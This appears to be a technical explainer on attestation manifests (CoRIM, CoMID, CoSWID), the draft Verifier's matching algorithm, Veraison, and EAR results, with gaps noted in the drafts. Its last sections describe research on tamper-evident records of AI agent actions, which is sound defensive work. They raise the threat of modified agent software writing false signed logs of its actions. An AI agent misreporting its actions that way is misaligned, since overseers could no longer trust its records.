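The number 560 marks a string of bytes, and the letter h introduces bytes in hexadecimal. The full class ID decodes to "acme-implementation-id-000000001". According to the triple, devices of this class should have a component called PRoT with the given SHA-256 digest. PRoT, short for PSA Root of Trust, is the firmware that the rest of the device's security depends on.

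Acme's tag has a second triple that differs only in its digest. The two triples describe two acceptable states of the same device, and a device should match only one at a time. Each acceptable state generally needs its own triple, although ranges, minimum security version numbers and integrity registers can cover several states at once.

A reference value triple can describe only one environment, so a machine with several environments needs several triples, and nothing links them. If an author wants to accept new firmware only together with a new configuration, separate triples for the two can't express that condition, because each matches on its own. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge this limit and refer authors to other triples, tag lists or rules in a profile.

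The triple also cannot mark a state as bad, although the draft's glossary defines reference values as representing a "desired or undesired state". It can only assert that its values are expected. To warn Verifiers about a particular firmware digest, a vendor would need a different kind of statement, such as a conditional endorsement.

### Endorsements

An endorsed values triple adds facts about an environment that do not appear in the Evidence. Its only condition is the environment's name. For example, a chip maker could use one to state that all processors of a certain class have passed a laboratory test. A Verifier would add this claim whenever it found such a processor, regardless of the processor's firmware.

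A conditional endorsement triple applies only if the environments it lists have the measurements it specifies. In the draft's example, a certifier has evaluated Acme's device and issued a certificate. The certifier's triple gives the device's class and the first of Acme's two digests as conditions, and the certificate number as the endorsement. A device with the second digest would still match Acme's reference values, but it would not get the certificate number.

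The triple can have several conditions, all of which must hold, and they can concern different environments. A manufacturer could therefore list the digests of the new firmware and the new configuration as conditions and endorse the pair as a tested combination. The Verifier's policy could then require that endorsement.

A condition can also name the keys of the parties whose claims it accepts. For example, a certifier could rely on a digest only if the manufacturer had confirmed it. Draft 12 still has an open editorial note about where Verifiers should compare authorities, so this feature may change.

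A conditional endorsement series is for properties that depend on the value of a single measurement. In the draft's example, version 1.0 of a component has a publicly listed vulnerability and version 2.0 does not. The series entry for 1.0 adds the vulnerability's identifier, and the entry for 2.0 adds a statement that there is none. The Verifier checks the entries in order and stops at the first match. The basic format has no field for vulnerability identifiers, so a profile would have to add one or designate the general text field for them.

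Separate conditional endorsements would work just as well for these two versions, because no component can match both. The order of entries in a series matters when their conditions overlap. For example, a component with security version number 6 satisfies both an entry that requires at least 5 and one that requires at least 3, so the author has to put the entry for 5 first. The draft specifies that entries go from the most precise condition to the least precise. All entries must also test the same kind of measurement, so a series cannot mix version numbers and digests.

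### Keys and the structure of the machine

Two types of triple concern cryptographic keys. An attest key triple is an endorsement that certain keys were securely installed in an Attesting Environment, which may use them to sign Evidence. A device identity triple does the same for keys that identify a device. The Verifier should check the keys in both types, for instance by looking for revocations or tracing a certificate back to a trust anchor, and may also require proof that the device holds the matching private key. If the check succeeds, the Verifier records the keys as endorsed.

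An author can give a key in full, as a certificate, or as a digest. Digests save space, but they only help the Verifier find a key. The Verifier still has to compare the full key it finds with the expected one.

A domain membership triple lists the parts of a whole. For the example service, the whole might be the server, with the confidential virtual machine and the GPU as its members. Members can have members of their own, as long as nothing contains itself, directly or indirectly. An integrator could publish such a triple to establish which parts belong together, and the Verifier's policy could require the Evidence to show the same composition.

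A trust dependency triple states that one part cannot be fully trusted until the Verifier has found certain other parts trustworthy. For example, an operating system depends on the program that loads it. According to the draft, a dependency typically exists in several situations, including when one component measures or loads another. If the inference server in the example service hashed the weight files, trust in those hashes would therefore depend on the server.

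The parts in a trust dependency triple must already be members of a domain, because the triple cannot introduce new parts. The triple also does not establish whether a part is trustworthy. The Verifier or the Relying Party may need to take further steps to determine that. If the Relying Party does so, the Attestation Result may have to include the dependencies.

The remaining type of triple links an environment to a CoSWID tag.

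### CoSWID and the ISO standard

CoSWID is a compact version of the Software Identification (SWID) tag, an older XML format standardized as ISO/IEC 19770-2:2015. A SWID tag identifies a release of a software product, a patch or an installation bundle. Organizations use the tags to track installed software and look up known vulnerabilities.

XML is wordy, and a detailed tag can be too large for a small device or a slow network. *Concise Software Identification Tags* (Birkholz, Fitzgerald-McKay and colleagues, 2023), published as RFC 9393, therefore defines a CBOR version. This version replaces 57 text labels with numbers, and in early experiments it reduced the size of typical tags by 50% to 85%. The hashes and names inside a tag take up as much space as before. ISO and the IETF maintain the two formats separately, so they could diverge.

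The US National Security Agency (NSA) describes NIST IR 8060, a NIST report on SWID tags, as an open substitute for the ISO text. In the documentation for RIM-Tool, its program for handling integrity manifests, the NSA adds that few systems require CoSWID tags so far.

Under the ISO standard, installing software also puts a tag on the machine, and removing the software removes the tag. The tags on a machine should therefore match its installed software, but Birkholz and colleagues warn in the RFC against relying on this. Some products install no tag, and on an open system many users can add or delete tags. Remote attestation avoids the problem when the tag supplies only the expected values and the Attester measures the actual files.

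### What a CoSWID tag contains

Every CoSWID tag has an identifier, a tag version, the software's name and the name of the organization that created the tag. The tag version lets the creator correct a mistake in the tag without implying that the software has changed. CoMID tags have an optional tag version for the same purpose.

There are four kinds of CoSWID tag:

- A primary tag describes an installed product.
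- A corpus tag describes a product before installation, such as an installer package.
- A patch tag describes an installed patch.
- A supplemental tag adds information to another tag.

Primary and corpus tags must give the software's version.

The tag lists files in a part called the payload, which can also contain directories. Those directories can contain files and further directories. A file entry must have a name and can also have a location, a size in bytes, a version and a hash. Each file can have only one hash, whereas CoMID allows several under different algorithms. A creator who converts an old SWID tag and doesn't know which algorithm produced a hash must enter 0 for the algorithm. The RFC warns that hashes without a known algorithm carry some risk of attack.

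The payload may list files that the machine doesn't have, because users can often leave out optional features during installation. A missing file is therefore not necessarily a sign of tampering. The creator can mark files as "key" if the software needs them to work properly. For the inference server, the creator could mark the main program as key but not an optional translation of its help pages.

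The payload can also list the processes the software will run and other resources, such as network ports. A process entry has the name that should appear in the machine's process list, but no standard field for a hash. A resource entry has only a type, described in words, and the RFC leaves further definition to future extensions.

A tag can replace the payload with a section called evidence, where a scanning tool records the software it found on a machine. This record has the same structure as a payload, plus optional fields such as the date and the device. It differs from Evidence in the RATS architecture because nothing in that structure shows that a protected Attesting Environment collected it.

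### Patches, supplements and signatures

A patch in CoSWID changes some of a product's files without changing its version number. If the version number changes, it is an update, and a new primary tag replaces the old one. A patch tag must have a link of type "patches" to the software it modifies.

Suppose the maker of the inference server replaces one faulty library without changing the server's version number. The primary tag still lists the old library's hash, and the patch tag lists the new one. A Verifier would have to combine the two tags to determine which files to expect. The RFC provides a link between the tags but no procedure for combining their file lists.

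A supplemental tag lets someone add information without changing the original tag. A company could use one to record its own license details for a product it has installed. The tag can identify its subject with a "supplemental" link, but unlike patch tags, supplemental tags are not explicitly required to include such a link.

Other links can point to an earlier release, a required product or the parts of a software bundle. A CoMID tag can link to another CoMID tag only to add information to it or to replace it if it contains errors.

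The RFC requires creators to sign CoSWID tags. A CoRIM's signature also protects the tags inside it, and the example in the CoRIM draft includes a CoSWID tag without its own signature. Anyone can enter any organization's name in a tag, as in a CoRIM, so the RFC leaves checking that the signer is the software's creator to local policy.

Unlike a CoRIM with a validity period, a CoSWID tag never expires, so Birkholz and colleagues advise checking for new versions through more than one channel.

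### The link between the two formats

A CoMID tag's author uses the CoMID-CoSWID linking triple to name a Target Environment and list the identifiers of one or more CoSWID tags, asserting that those tags contain the environment's expected measurements. The author can thus describe the machine and leave the list of files to the software's maker.

The triple is optional for Verifiers, and the CoRIM draft does not fully explain how to use it. A Verifier has to confirm that it can find the linked CoSWID tags. The draft describes how to convert reference values, endorsements, keys and the machine's structure into the internal form that the Verifier compares with Evidence, but not how to convert the files in a CoSWID payload. A Verifier that followed the published procedure would therefore find the tags but not compare their hashes with Evidence.

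A profile or the developers of a Verifier could fill this gap, but they would have to specify which measurement in the Evidence corresponds to which file, whether the path has to match as well as the name, and what to do when an optional file is missing. Two Verifiers with different rules could produce different results for the same machine. Until there is a standard procedure, hashes in a CoMID reference value triple are the safer choice for anyone who needs consistent results.

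### Comparing the two formats

| Subject | CoMID | CoSWID |
|---|---|---|
| One file | Digests under several algorithms and a name | Name, location, size, version and one hash |
| A set of files | A measurement for each file, or one for the whole set | A directory tree with an entry for each file |
| A running component | Versions, flags, registers and other measured values | A process name |

CoSWID describes a single file more fully than CoMID, which has no fields for a file's location or size. Without a location, files with the same name in different directories, such as two copies of `config.json`, can be confused, although an author can avoid this by using the full path as the measurement key. Unlike CoSWID, CoMID accepts several digests for a file, so an author can add a newer hash algorithm while older Attesters continue to report the previous one.

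CoSWID is also convenient for a set of files, because the tag can follow the layout of the disk. In CoMID, the author can put one measurement per file in a single reference value triple, and the Evidence must then match all of them. If two of the files each have two acceptable versions, listing every combination as a complete state takes four triples. A single digest for the whole set is shorter, but the draft doesn't specify how to combine the files, so the author and the Attester have to agree on details such as their order. CoSWID has no standard field for a directory's hash.

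Neither a CoMID nor a CoSWID shows that a machine has no files beyond those listed. A Verifier that applies a CoMID triple ignores measurements that the triple does not include, and CoSWID has no comparison procedure at all. A policy that forbids extra files would need a separate rule.

CoMID is much better suited than CoSWID to describing a running component. It can state that a component should not be in debug mode, that its security version number should be at least 7, or that a register should hold a certain value after startup. One of its flags shows whether the component was measured after it was loaded into memory. A Verifier can check these expected values only if the Attesting Environment reports corresponding values in its Evidence. A CoSWID tag could give a Verifier the expected name of a process, but a malicious program can use the same name.

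Software makers may still have reason to provide both CoMID and CoSWID tags. Inventory and vulnerability tools can use a CoSWID tag without supporting attestation, while Verifiers have defined rules to follow when processing CoMID. A maker that published the same hashes in both formats would have to update both with every release, or a machine with the correct files could fail appraisal.

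## How a verifier compares evidence with reference values

The CoRIM draft contains a reference Verifier, which is a step-by-step procedure for using the statements in a manifest. Birkholz and colleagues included it so that different Verifiers would treat the same inputs alike. They recommend the procedure for any Verifier that processes CoRIMs, but developers can choose how to store the data internally. It has four phases:

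1. The Verifier checks its inputs and converts them to a common form.
2. It loads the Evidence into a working record called the Appraisal Claims Set.
3. It compares the Evidence with reference values and records any matches.
4. It adds the endorsements that apply.

The Verifier then hands the Appraisal Claims Set to a policy, which judges whether the Attester is acceptable.

### The Appraisal Claims Set

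The Appraisal Claims Set, or claims set for short, lists what various parties have claimed about one Attester. A Verifier that deals with several Attesters at once keeps a separate claims set for each. The draft calls an entry an Environment-Claim Tuple. An entry for ordinary measurements has these parts:

- the environment, which is the part of the Attester that the entry describes
- the measured elements in that environment, each with its values and an optional measurement key
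- the authority, which is the cryptographic key of whoever makes the claim
- the type, which is Evidence, reference value or endorsement
- the profile, if the source used one

Other kinds of entry hold cryptographic keys, the members of a larger whole, and trust dependencies.

Every entry in the claims set must have an authority. The same digest can therefore appear twice, once because the device reported it and once because the manufacturer recognized it. The order of the entries does not matter, because all of them are asserted together. The Verifier merges entries that have the same environment, type, authority and profile. It must not merge two elements with different values for the same field, because they describe different states.

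### Phase 1: checking and converting the inputs

The Verifier first collects manifests, keys and Evidence, and accepts no more inputs until the appraisal ends. After discarding expired, revoked and wrongly signed manifests, it extracts the tags and discards any that are malformed. If even one integer range in a tag has a minimum above its maximum, the Verifier must discard the whole tag, including all its valid reference values.

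The Verifier must authenticate the Evidence before using it. This usually means checking a signature, but unsigned Evidence is acceptable if the protocol that delivers it provides the necessary security.

Each kind of hardware has its own Evidence format, so the CoRIM draft relies on profiles and other documents to define how Evidence is converted. *Evidence Transformations* (D'Amato, Draper and Smith, 2025) specifies conversions for three formats. The first is a set of certificate extensions for DICE, a scheme in which each layer of a device signs the measurements of the layer above it. The second is SPDM, a protocol for requesting measurements from hardware components. The third, Concise Evidence, uses many of the same data structures as CoMID, so the Verifier can copy its environments and measurements almost unchanged.

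The conversion also fills in the authority. D'Amato and colleagues require the Verifier to record the key that signed the Evidence and the keys of every signer in its certificate chain. An endorsement can then apply to Evidence from one device or from any device whose certificate leads back to a certain manufacturer.

Draft 02 of *Evidence Transformations*, which expired in April 2026, appears to contain a conversion mistake that can make an otherwise correct comparison give the wrong result. When a DICE certificate reports that debug mode is on, the conversion sets the debug flag in the claims set to false, and when debug mode is off, it sets the flag to true. Most DICE flags are negative, such as "not secure", and need to be reversed, but the debug and recovery flags are not negative and should not be reversed. A Verifier that followed this text literally would accept a machine in debug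 mode when the manifest required debug mode to be off.

The Verifier converts most statements in a manifest into pairs, each with a condition to look for in the claims set and an addition to make if the condition holds. For a reference value, the condition is the environment and its expected measurements. The addition has the same environment and the Reference Value Provider's authority, but no measurements yet. For an endorsement, the addition already contains the endorsed values. The Verifier keeps the pairs in a staging area until it needs them.

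### Phase 2: loading the Evidence

The Verifier unconditionally adds all authenticated Evidence to the claims set under the Attester's authority. At this point the claims set contains only the Attester's claims about itself, which nobody else has confirmed.

Phases 3 and 4 then use an algorithm called "match and augment", which in simplified form is:

```
for each pair in the staging area:
    if the claims set satisfies pair.condition:
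        if pair is a reference value:
            copy the matching Evidence into pair.addition
        try to add pair.addition to the claims set
        if the addition is invalid:
            stop, and fail the appraisal
return the claims set
```

If a condition does not match, the Verifier moves on to the next pair. The algorithm therefore processes a device with unknown firmware without an error, and the device's claims set has fewer entries. But an invalid addition ends the whole appraisal, for instance when a key triple matches but none of its keys passes verification, or when a new entry would make a component contain itself.

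The order of the pairs can affect the outcome. Suppose a laboratory certifies some firmware, and an insurer endorses any device with the laboratory's certificate. If the Verifier processed the insurer's statement first, it would find no certificate and skip the endorsement. The Verifier must therefore process a statement only after any others that could add entries relevant to its condition. It can sort the statements beforehand or reprocess some of them after the claims set changes. The draft's pseudocode assumes they are already sorted.

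### Phase 3: corroborating the Evidence

The Verifier compares reference values only with entries of the Evidence type. When it finds a match, it adds an entry that repeats the Evidence under the Reference Value Provider's authority. Birkholz and colleagues call the result "corroborated Evidence".

The Verifier copies values from the Evidence rather than the manifest because the claims set describes the device's actual state, and the manifest describes only possible states. For example, a manufacturer may list two acceptable digests for the same firmware. If the Verifier copied both into the claims set, the device would appear to have two versions of its firmware at once. Similarly, if the manifest requires a security version number of at least 7 and the device reports 9, the new entry should contain 9 rather than the range.

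The Attester's own entry shows only that the device reported a digest. The second entry adds the manufacturer's authority, so an endorsement or a policy applied in a later step can also require that the manufacturer has recognized the digest.

Draft 12 is inconsistent about how much of the Evidence to copy. Under the processing rules, the Verifier copies the entire list of elements from the matching Evidence entry, but in the worked example it copies only the element that matched. Suppose a device reports its bootloader and main firmware in one entry, and the manufacturer's manifest covers only the bootloader. Under the processing rules, the new entry would also contain the main firmware's digest and carry the manufacturer's authority, even though the manufacturer never listed that digest. Tampered firmware could then appear to have the manufacturer's approval. Developers can avoid this by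 copying only the matching elements, but if they interpret the draft differently, their Verifiers would produce different claims sets.

The environment in the new entry comes from the manifest, which may name only a class. If a server has two GPUs of the same class and only one has approved firmware, that GPU satisfies the condition, and the Verifier adds an entry for the class that doesn't show which GPU matched. A policy that only required a corroborated entry for the class would pass even though the other GPU's firmware isn't approved. The policy has to check that every Evidence entry for a GPU has a corroborated counterpart with the same values.

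### Phase 4: adding endorsements

An endorsement's condition can match Evidence, corroborated Evidence or an earlier endorsement. If the condition matches, the Verifier adds the endorsed values under the Endorser's authority.

Evidence alone can satisfy the condition, so an endorsement can apply without a matching reference value. If a manufacturer stopped listing some firmware as acceptable, a certifier's endorsement of that firmware would still apply until it expired or the certifier withdrew it. The certifier could guard against this by including the manufacturer's key in the condition, so that only a corroborated entry would match. However, the draft's pseudocode for converting conditional endorsements omits the key. A Verifier built from that pseudocode would accept the device's uncorroborated report and apply the endorsement more widely than the certifier intended. The corresponding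 pseudocode for a conditional endorsement series keeps the key.

Birkholz and colleagues say their pseudocode is meant to be read, not executed, and developers should take that warning seriously. For example, the function for trust dependencies is meant to check that every component in a dependency belongs to the right domain, but as written it reports a match even after finding a component that does not.

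The draft also questions, in an editorial note, whether endorsements should be matched against corroborated Evidence. If the editors removed that option, a certifier would need another way to require the manufacturer's approval.

### The comparison rules

A reference value matches if everything in it is also in the Evidence, with a satisfactory value. The Verifier ignores anything in the Evidence that the reference value does not mention. Suppose a reference value gives a component's digest and its name, "PRoT". Evidence with the right digest and name matches even if it also includes a version number, but Evidence with the right digest and no name does not match. Each added detail makes the reference value stricter, so it is safest to include only details that the Attester is known to report.

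The rule applies to whole elements as well as to their fields. All the elements in a reference value must be in the Evidence, and the Verifier ignores any others. A manifest can therefore cover a few registers of a Trusted Platform Module even if the module always reports all of them. Similarly, an extra file beside a model's weights would not prevent a match.

The same rules apply to the conditions of endorsements. The following table summarizes them.

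| Item | When it matches |
|---|---|
| Environment | Every part of the name in the condition is present and identical |
| Measurement key | Both keys are identical, or both are missing |
| Version | The two versions are equal |
| Security version number | The numbers are equal, or the reported number is at least the required minimum |
| Digests | There is at least one shared algorithm, and the digests agree for every shared algorithm |
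| Flags | Every flag in the condition is present with the same value |
| Raw value | The lengths are equal, and so are all the bits that the mask selects |
| Integrity registers | Every register in the condition is present, and its digests match |
| Cryptographic keys | The keys in the condition match the reported keys in the same order |
| General numbers, text and bytes | The value is equal or, where the field allows it, belongs to a set or range |
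| Names, serial numbers and addresses | The encoded values are identical |
| A field the Verifier does not recognize | Never |

Measurement keys are an exception to the general rule. A reference value without a key matches only a measurement that also lacks one, so an author can't omit the key to match any element with a given digest.

The verifier doesn't treat versions as ordered, even when the numbering scheme defines an order, so an author can't use the version field to accept version 2.1 and everything after it. A minimum security version number can do this if the Attester reports a security version number.

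A missing flag means that the mode is unknown, so the comparison fails if the manifest requires debug mode to be off and the Evidence does not include the debug flag. This is the cautious choice, but devices that never report a required flag will always fail the comparison.

#### Digests

The Verifier compares the digests for every hash algorithm that the manifest and the Evidence share. For example, if the manifest has SHA-256 and SHA-384 digests and the Evidence has only SHA-384, the Verifier compares only the SHA-384 digests. If the Evidence has both, both must match. If the manifest and the Evidence share no algorithm, the comparison fails.

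Requiring digests to match for every shared algorithm prevents a downgrade attack. Suppose a manifest contains a digest from an old, weak algorithm alongside a SHA-256 digest, and an attacker builds malicious firmware with the same weak digest. If one matching digest were enough, the malicious firmware would pass. Under the draft's rule, it fails if the Evidence also includes a SHA-256 digest. If the Evidence has only the weak digest, the firmware still passes, so manifest authors should leave weak digests out when they can.

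A hash algorithm can have both a number and a text name, so a Verifier also has to recognize when two identifiers refer to the same algorithm. Otherwise it might mistake a strong shared algorithm for two different ones and compare only a weaker digest. The draft recommends using the number when both exist, although its own example uses the text name "sha-256".

A digest entry must not list the same algorithm twice. If it does, the comparison always fails, whether the entry is in the manifest or the Evidence. For example, if two versions of a file are acceptable and a manifest puts both SHA-256 digests in one entry, neither version can match, so each digest needs its own record.

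### A worked example

Birkholz and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the Acme device and its certifier. Acme's two acceptable digests for the PRoT firmware are 9a27…86aa and a3fe…5065. The certifier's conditional endorsement adds the certificate number 1234567890123 - 12345 only to devices whose firmware has the first digest.

The draft works through the appraisal of a device with the 9a27 firmware. The right-hand column below shows the result of applying the same rules to a device with the a3fe firmware. Each cell lists the full claims set and the party that makes each claim.

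| After phase | Device with the 9a27 firmware | Device with the a3fe firmware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | Empty |
| 2 | Device: digest 9a27…86aa | Device: digest a3fe…5065 |
| 3 | Device: digest 9a27…86aa; Acme: digest 9a27…86aa | Device: digest a3fe…5065; Acme: digest a3fe…5065 |
| 4 | Device: digest 9a27…86aa; Acme: digest 9a27…86aa; Certifier: certificate 1234567890123 - 12345 | Device: digest a3fe…5065; Acme: digest a3fe…5065 |

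In phase 1, the Verifier checks the signatures on both manifests and on the Evidence. The staging area then contains Acme's two reference values and the certifier's endorsement. In phase 2, the Verifier adds the device's Evidence under the device's public key. This entry also contains an identifier for the individual device, which the Verifier ignores in the comparisons because neither manifest includes it.

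In phase 3, the Verifier tries both of Acme's reference values. For the device with the 9a27 firmware, the first value matches the Evidence on environment, measurement key, digest, component name and key identifier, so the Verifier repeats the Evidence under the authority of Acme's signing certificate. The reference value for a3fe has the same environment but a different digest, so it has no effect. For the other device, the a3fe value matches and the 9a27 value has no effect.

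In phase 4, the Verifier looks for the 9a27 digest that the certifier's condition requires. It finds the digest on the first device and adds the certificate number under the certifier's authority. The second device has no entry with that digest, so its claims set stays the same.

A device with tampered firmware would match neither of Acme's reference values. After phase 4, its claims set would contain only the device's own report of an unknown digest. The algorithm would finish normally, so a policy has to check whether Acme's entry is missing.

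### What the algorithm leaves to policy

The algorithm does not determine whether a device is acceptable. Given the same claims set, one Verifier Owner might accept any device with an entry from Acme, while another might also require the certificate. Reference Value Providers and Endorsers can suggest how to make a comparison, but according to Thaler and colleagues, the Verifier Owner has the final say over the Appraisal Policy for Evidence.

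The policy also has to account for who made each claim. Once the Verifier has accepted a manifest, the algorithm records its matches under the signer's key, regardless of which component they concern. For example, a network card maker's manifest could contain a reference value for Acme's firmware, and a match would produce a corroborated entry under the card maker's key. A policy that accepted corroboration from anyone would let the card maker approve Acme's firmware. Thaler and colleagues suggest listing in the policy which trust anchors are acceptable for each class of Target Environment.

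If an Endorser's old and new statements contradict each other and both are still valid, the Verifier adds both to the claims set, and the algorithm doesn't give priority to the newer one. A vendor can also use a conditional endorsement to warn about a vulnerable version, but the warning is only added to the claims set and has no effect unless the policy checks for it.

Trust dependencies also need further checks. If an operating system depends on its loader, the draft recommends that the verifier use later phases to look for corroborated Evidence about the loader before trusting the operating system.

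In these later phases, the Verifier can add claims for the results of extra checks under its own authority, and for the policy's conclusions under the Verifier Owner's authority. It then selects the claims that the Relying Party needs and puts them in the Attestation Result. The draft does not specify a policy language or a detailed procedure for these phases, so two Verifiers with identical claims sets can give different results.

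### CoSWID tags in the algorithm

In phase 1, the Verifier extracts and validates CoSWID tags and resolves any links to them, but draft 12 has no step that turns their file hashes into reference values. The draft describes how to convert six kinds of input (Evidence, reference values, endorsed values, keys, domain memberships and trust dependencies), but not CoSWID tags or the links to them. The staging area has no place for these tags or links, and phases 3 and 4 use only what it contains.

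*Evidence Transformations* converts measurements, identity keys and attestation keys from Concise Evidence, but not CoSWID file lists, so it does not fill the gap.

For example, the maker of the inference server could publish a CoSWID tag with the hashes of its 200 files and link to it from a CoMID tag. An Attester might report those hashes in its Evidence. A Verifier that followed the draft would accept both tags and resolve the link, but the claims set would contain only the Attester's report of the hashes. The Verifier would therefore reject a server with the correct files if its policy required corroboration, and accept one with a modified file if it did not.

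The publisher can avoid this by writing the hashes as CoMID reference values, with each file's path as the measurement key and its hash as the digest. The Attester must then report the files under the same environment and keys. The publisher also has to decide how to group the files, because if all 200 are in one triple, a single missing file prevents the match, even if it is an optional translation of the help pages.

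With a separate triple for each file, a missing file affects only its own triple. The policy then has to check that all the essential files have corroborated entries. Separate triples also depend on the Verifier copying only the matching elements in phase 3. If it copied the whole list from the Evidence, one correct file would put all the others under the publisher's authority. A compromise is to use one triple for the essential files and separate triples for the optional ones.

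A publisher could also list file paths with their digests in the integrity registers field. This field accepts text names as well as register numbers, and the draft allows it for measured objects other than hardware registers. All the listed files would again have to be present, and the Attester would have to report them in the same field. Publishers who already have CoSWID tags could generate any of these forms automatically.

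## Veraison and other software that consumes reference values

The CoRIM draft lists only one implementation, Project Veraison, whose name is short for "verification of attestation". The project describes its products as components for building a verification service. It is a Linux Foundation project, and its CoRIM code has the permissive Apache 2.0 license.

According to Birkholz and colleagues, Veraison has three CoRIM libraries. Two of them, in Go and Rust, read and write manifests. The third appraises Evidence using the reference Verifier's procedure. The command-line tool cocli lets people create, sign, check, display and upload manifests without writing a program.

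The draft rates this software as "alpha" and states that it covers the whole protocol as of draft 06, which is six revisions behind the current draft 12. Contributors supplied these statements, and the IETF did not check them. A publisher that writes a manifest to draft 12 should therefore test it with the Veraison version its customers use.

### The Veraison services

A separate repository combines Veraison's components into a working Verifier. In its documentation, Project Veraison describes two services that face the outside world and a third that does most of the work behind them:

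- The provisioning service accepts CoRIMs from Endorsers and Reference Value Providers.
- The verification service accepts Evidence from an Attester or a Relying Party, so it suits both the passport and the background-check pattern.
- Veraison Trusted Services, or VTS, extracts and stores the contents of manifests and appraises Evidence.

VTS has a plug-in for each attestation scheme, meaning each kind of Evidence and the manifests that go with it. When a manifest arrives, the plug-in extracts its trust anchors and endorsements, which in Veraison's documentation include reference values. VTS saves them in two key-value stores, and an administrator can print the contents with `veraison stores`.

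When Evidence arrives, the plug-in extracts the claims and uses them to build a lookup key. VTS uses this key to fetch both the trust anchor for verifying the signature and the reference values for the comparison. Existing plug-ins cover Arm's PSA and CCA, AMD's SEV-SNP, Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), and Parsec, a software layer that gives programs a common interface to security hardware.

The reference Verifier in the CoRIM draft applies one comparison algorithm to every kind of Attester, but each plug-in in the Veraison services has its own appraisal code. A service can therefore accept a CoRIM without following the draft's algorithm, and two plug-ins can check different things.

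After the plug-in finishes, an administrator's policy can change the outcome. Veraison runs policies with Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine whose rules are written in Rego. The policy receives the claims from the Evidence, the session details and the plug-in's result. Administrators upload policies with another command-line tool, pocli.

The simplest way to try Veraison is to run it in Docker containers, but Project Veraison warns that this setup is not hardened and cannot handle heavy traffic. Arm's *Build a CCA Attestation Service on AWS with Veraison* explains how to run Veraison on Amazon's cloud as a Verifier for CCA Evidence.

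### From manifest to result

Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, documented a full cycle with Veraison on a single workstation. The Attester was a software emulation of a TPM. Software can extend a TPM's registers but not overwrite them:

```
new value = SHA-256(old value followed by the measurement)
```

A register's value therefore depends on all measurements so far and their order. On request, the TPM signs a quote, which contains a digest of selected registers and some data from the caller, usually a nonce.

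Sokolov used four registers. Three held hashes of the strings "firmware-v1", "bootloader-v1" and "kernel-v1", which stood in for real software. The fourth held a digest from the record of an AI agent's action. The reference value was the SHA-256 digest of the four register values concatenated.

The cycle had six steps:

1. `cocli comid create` produced two CoMID tags, one with the public key that verifies the quotes and one with the expected digest.
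2. `cocli corim create` wrapped both tags in a CoRIM that named the profile for this kind of TPM Evidence.
3. `cocli corim submit` sent the CoRIM to the provisioning service.
4. The client opened a session with the verification service, which returned a 32-byte nonce and an address for the session.
5. The TPM signed a quote that included the nonce. The client added the machine's identifier and sent everything to the session's address.
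6. The service reported that the session was complete and returned a signed Attestation Result.

The machine's identifier, a UUID, had to be the same in both CoMID tags and in the Evidence, or Veraison could not find the key or the reference value. The provisioning service rejected manifests whose media type or profile name differed even slightly from the required one.

The cycle had no signing step and used the media type for unsigned manifests, so it did not test whether Veraison checks a manifest's signature or attributes reference values to the right signer. Both would matter to the law firm if several companies supplied reference values for the example service.

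### The EAR result format

Veraison returns an EAT Attestation Result (EAR). *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit et al., 2026) defines an EAR as an EAT, in JSON or CBOR, with a separate appraisal for each Attester. For the example service, one EAR could contain an appraisal of the confidential virtual machine and another of the GPU.

Each appraisal must have an overall status of "none", "affirming", "warning" or "contraindicated". These statuses come from another IETF draft, *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI). An appraisal normally also has a trustworthiness vector, which gives numerical ratings in up to eight categories.

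| Category | What the rating is about |
|---|---|
| Instance identity | Whether the Verifier recognizes this particular Attester |
| Configuration | The Attester's settings |
| Executables | Code and other objects loaded into memory |
| File system | Files and directories |
| Hardware | Whether the hardware and its firmware are genuine |
| Runtime opaque | Whether outsiders can read the Attester's memory |
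| Storage opaque | Whether outsiders can read its stored data |
| Sourced data | Data that the Attester takes from other systems |

A rating of 2 is affirming, 32 to 95 is a warning, and 96 to 127 is contraindicated. A missing rating or a 0 means the Verifier makes no assertion about that category.

The overall status must be no better than the worst rating, but missing ratings do not lower it. In one of the draft's examples, an Arm CCA realm has the status "affirming" even though the Verifier rated only its identity. Fossati and colleagues explain that the platform's Verifier may have no reference values for the workload, in which case the Relying Party has to complete the appraisal. If the law firm's software read only the status, it might send contracts to a server whose model nobody had checked.

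No category is specifically for AI models. Weight files could count as loaded objects, as files or as data from another system, so two Verifiers might report the same problem in different categories. An EAR can also include claims from the Evidence, such as the weight digests, and it allows extensions.

Veraison's results in Sokolov's run used the project's own 2023 EAR profile. Draft 04 of the EAR specification, from May 2026, requires a different profile identifier and spells some field names differently. A Relying Party that strictly followed the draft would reject those results. The format is still changing, and the IETF posted draft 06 on November 19, 2026.

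### An agent's action record as Evidence

Sokolov's experiment concerned accountability for AI agents. An agent that makes payments or changes files can keep a signed log, but the software that takes these actions also writes the log. If someone has modified that software, it can write a false log with a valid signature.

Sokolov's proposed record, called an Action Evidence Package, states what an agent did, who authorized it and what the outcome was. In the experiment, the fourth TPM register held a digest of the outcome, so the TPM's signature also covered that digest. Sokolov submitted three quotes to Veraison:

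| Case | Change | Status | Executables rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good state | None | Affirming | 2 |
| Swapped outcome | A different outcome in the fourth register | Contraindicated | 33 |
| Tampered quote | One changed byte | Contraindicated | 99 |

In *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026), all three of Veraison's verdicts were what a user would want. For the tampered quote, Veraison rated every category 99 and reported that the signature check had failed. In the other two cases, it gave a rating of 0 in every category except executables. Sokolov also confirmed the good quote's digest and signature with a separate program.

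The rating of 33 is only a warning, but the overall status was contraindicated. Sokolov left this discrepancy as a question for Veraison's maintainers. The EAR draft allows the combination because it only forbids an overall status better than the worst rating.

The experiment shows that existing software can take a digest from a CoRIM, compare it with Evidence and issue a signed result. However, the reference value in the experiment applied to only one record. An agent that takes a thousand actions produces a thousand records with different digests, and nobody can publish those digests in advance.

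In *AEP over RATS*, a later version of the proposal, Sokolov (2026) acknowledges this limit and suggests a different method. The manifest would list the approved state of the machine before it records an action. The Verifier would then repeat the TPM's calculation to add the record's digest to that state, and compare the result with the quote. The Veraison plug-in in the experiment compares only a finished digest, so it would need new code for this.

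Even then, the Verifier could not tell whether the outcome was true, because the quote would also match if the agent's software had measured a false outcome from the start. Sokolov accepts that a record's truth depends on the software that writes and measures it. The experiment also did not measure a model, and its emulated TPM offered no hardware protection.

### The missing freshness check

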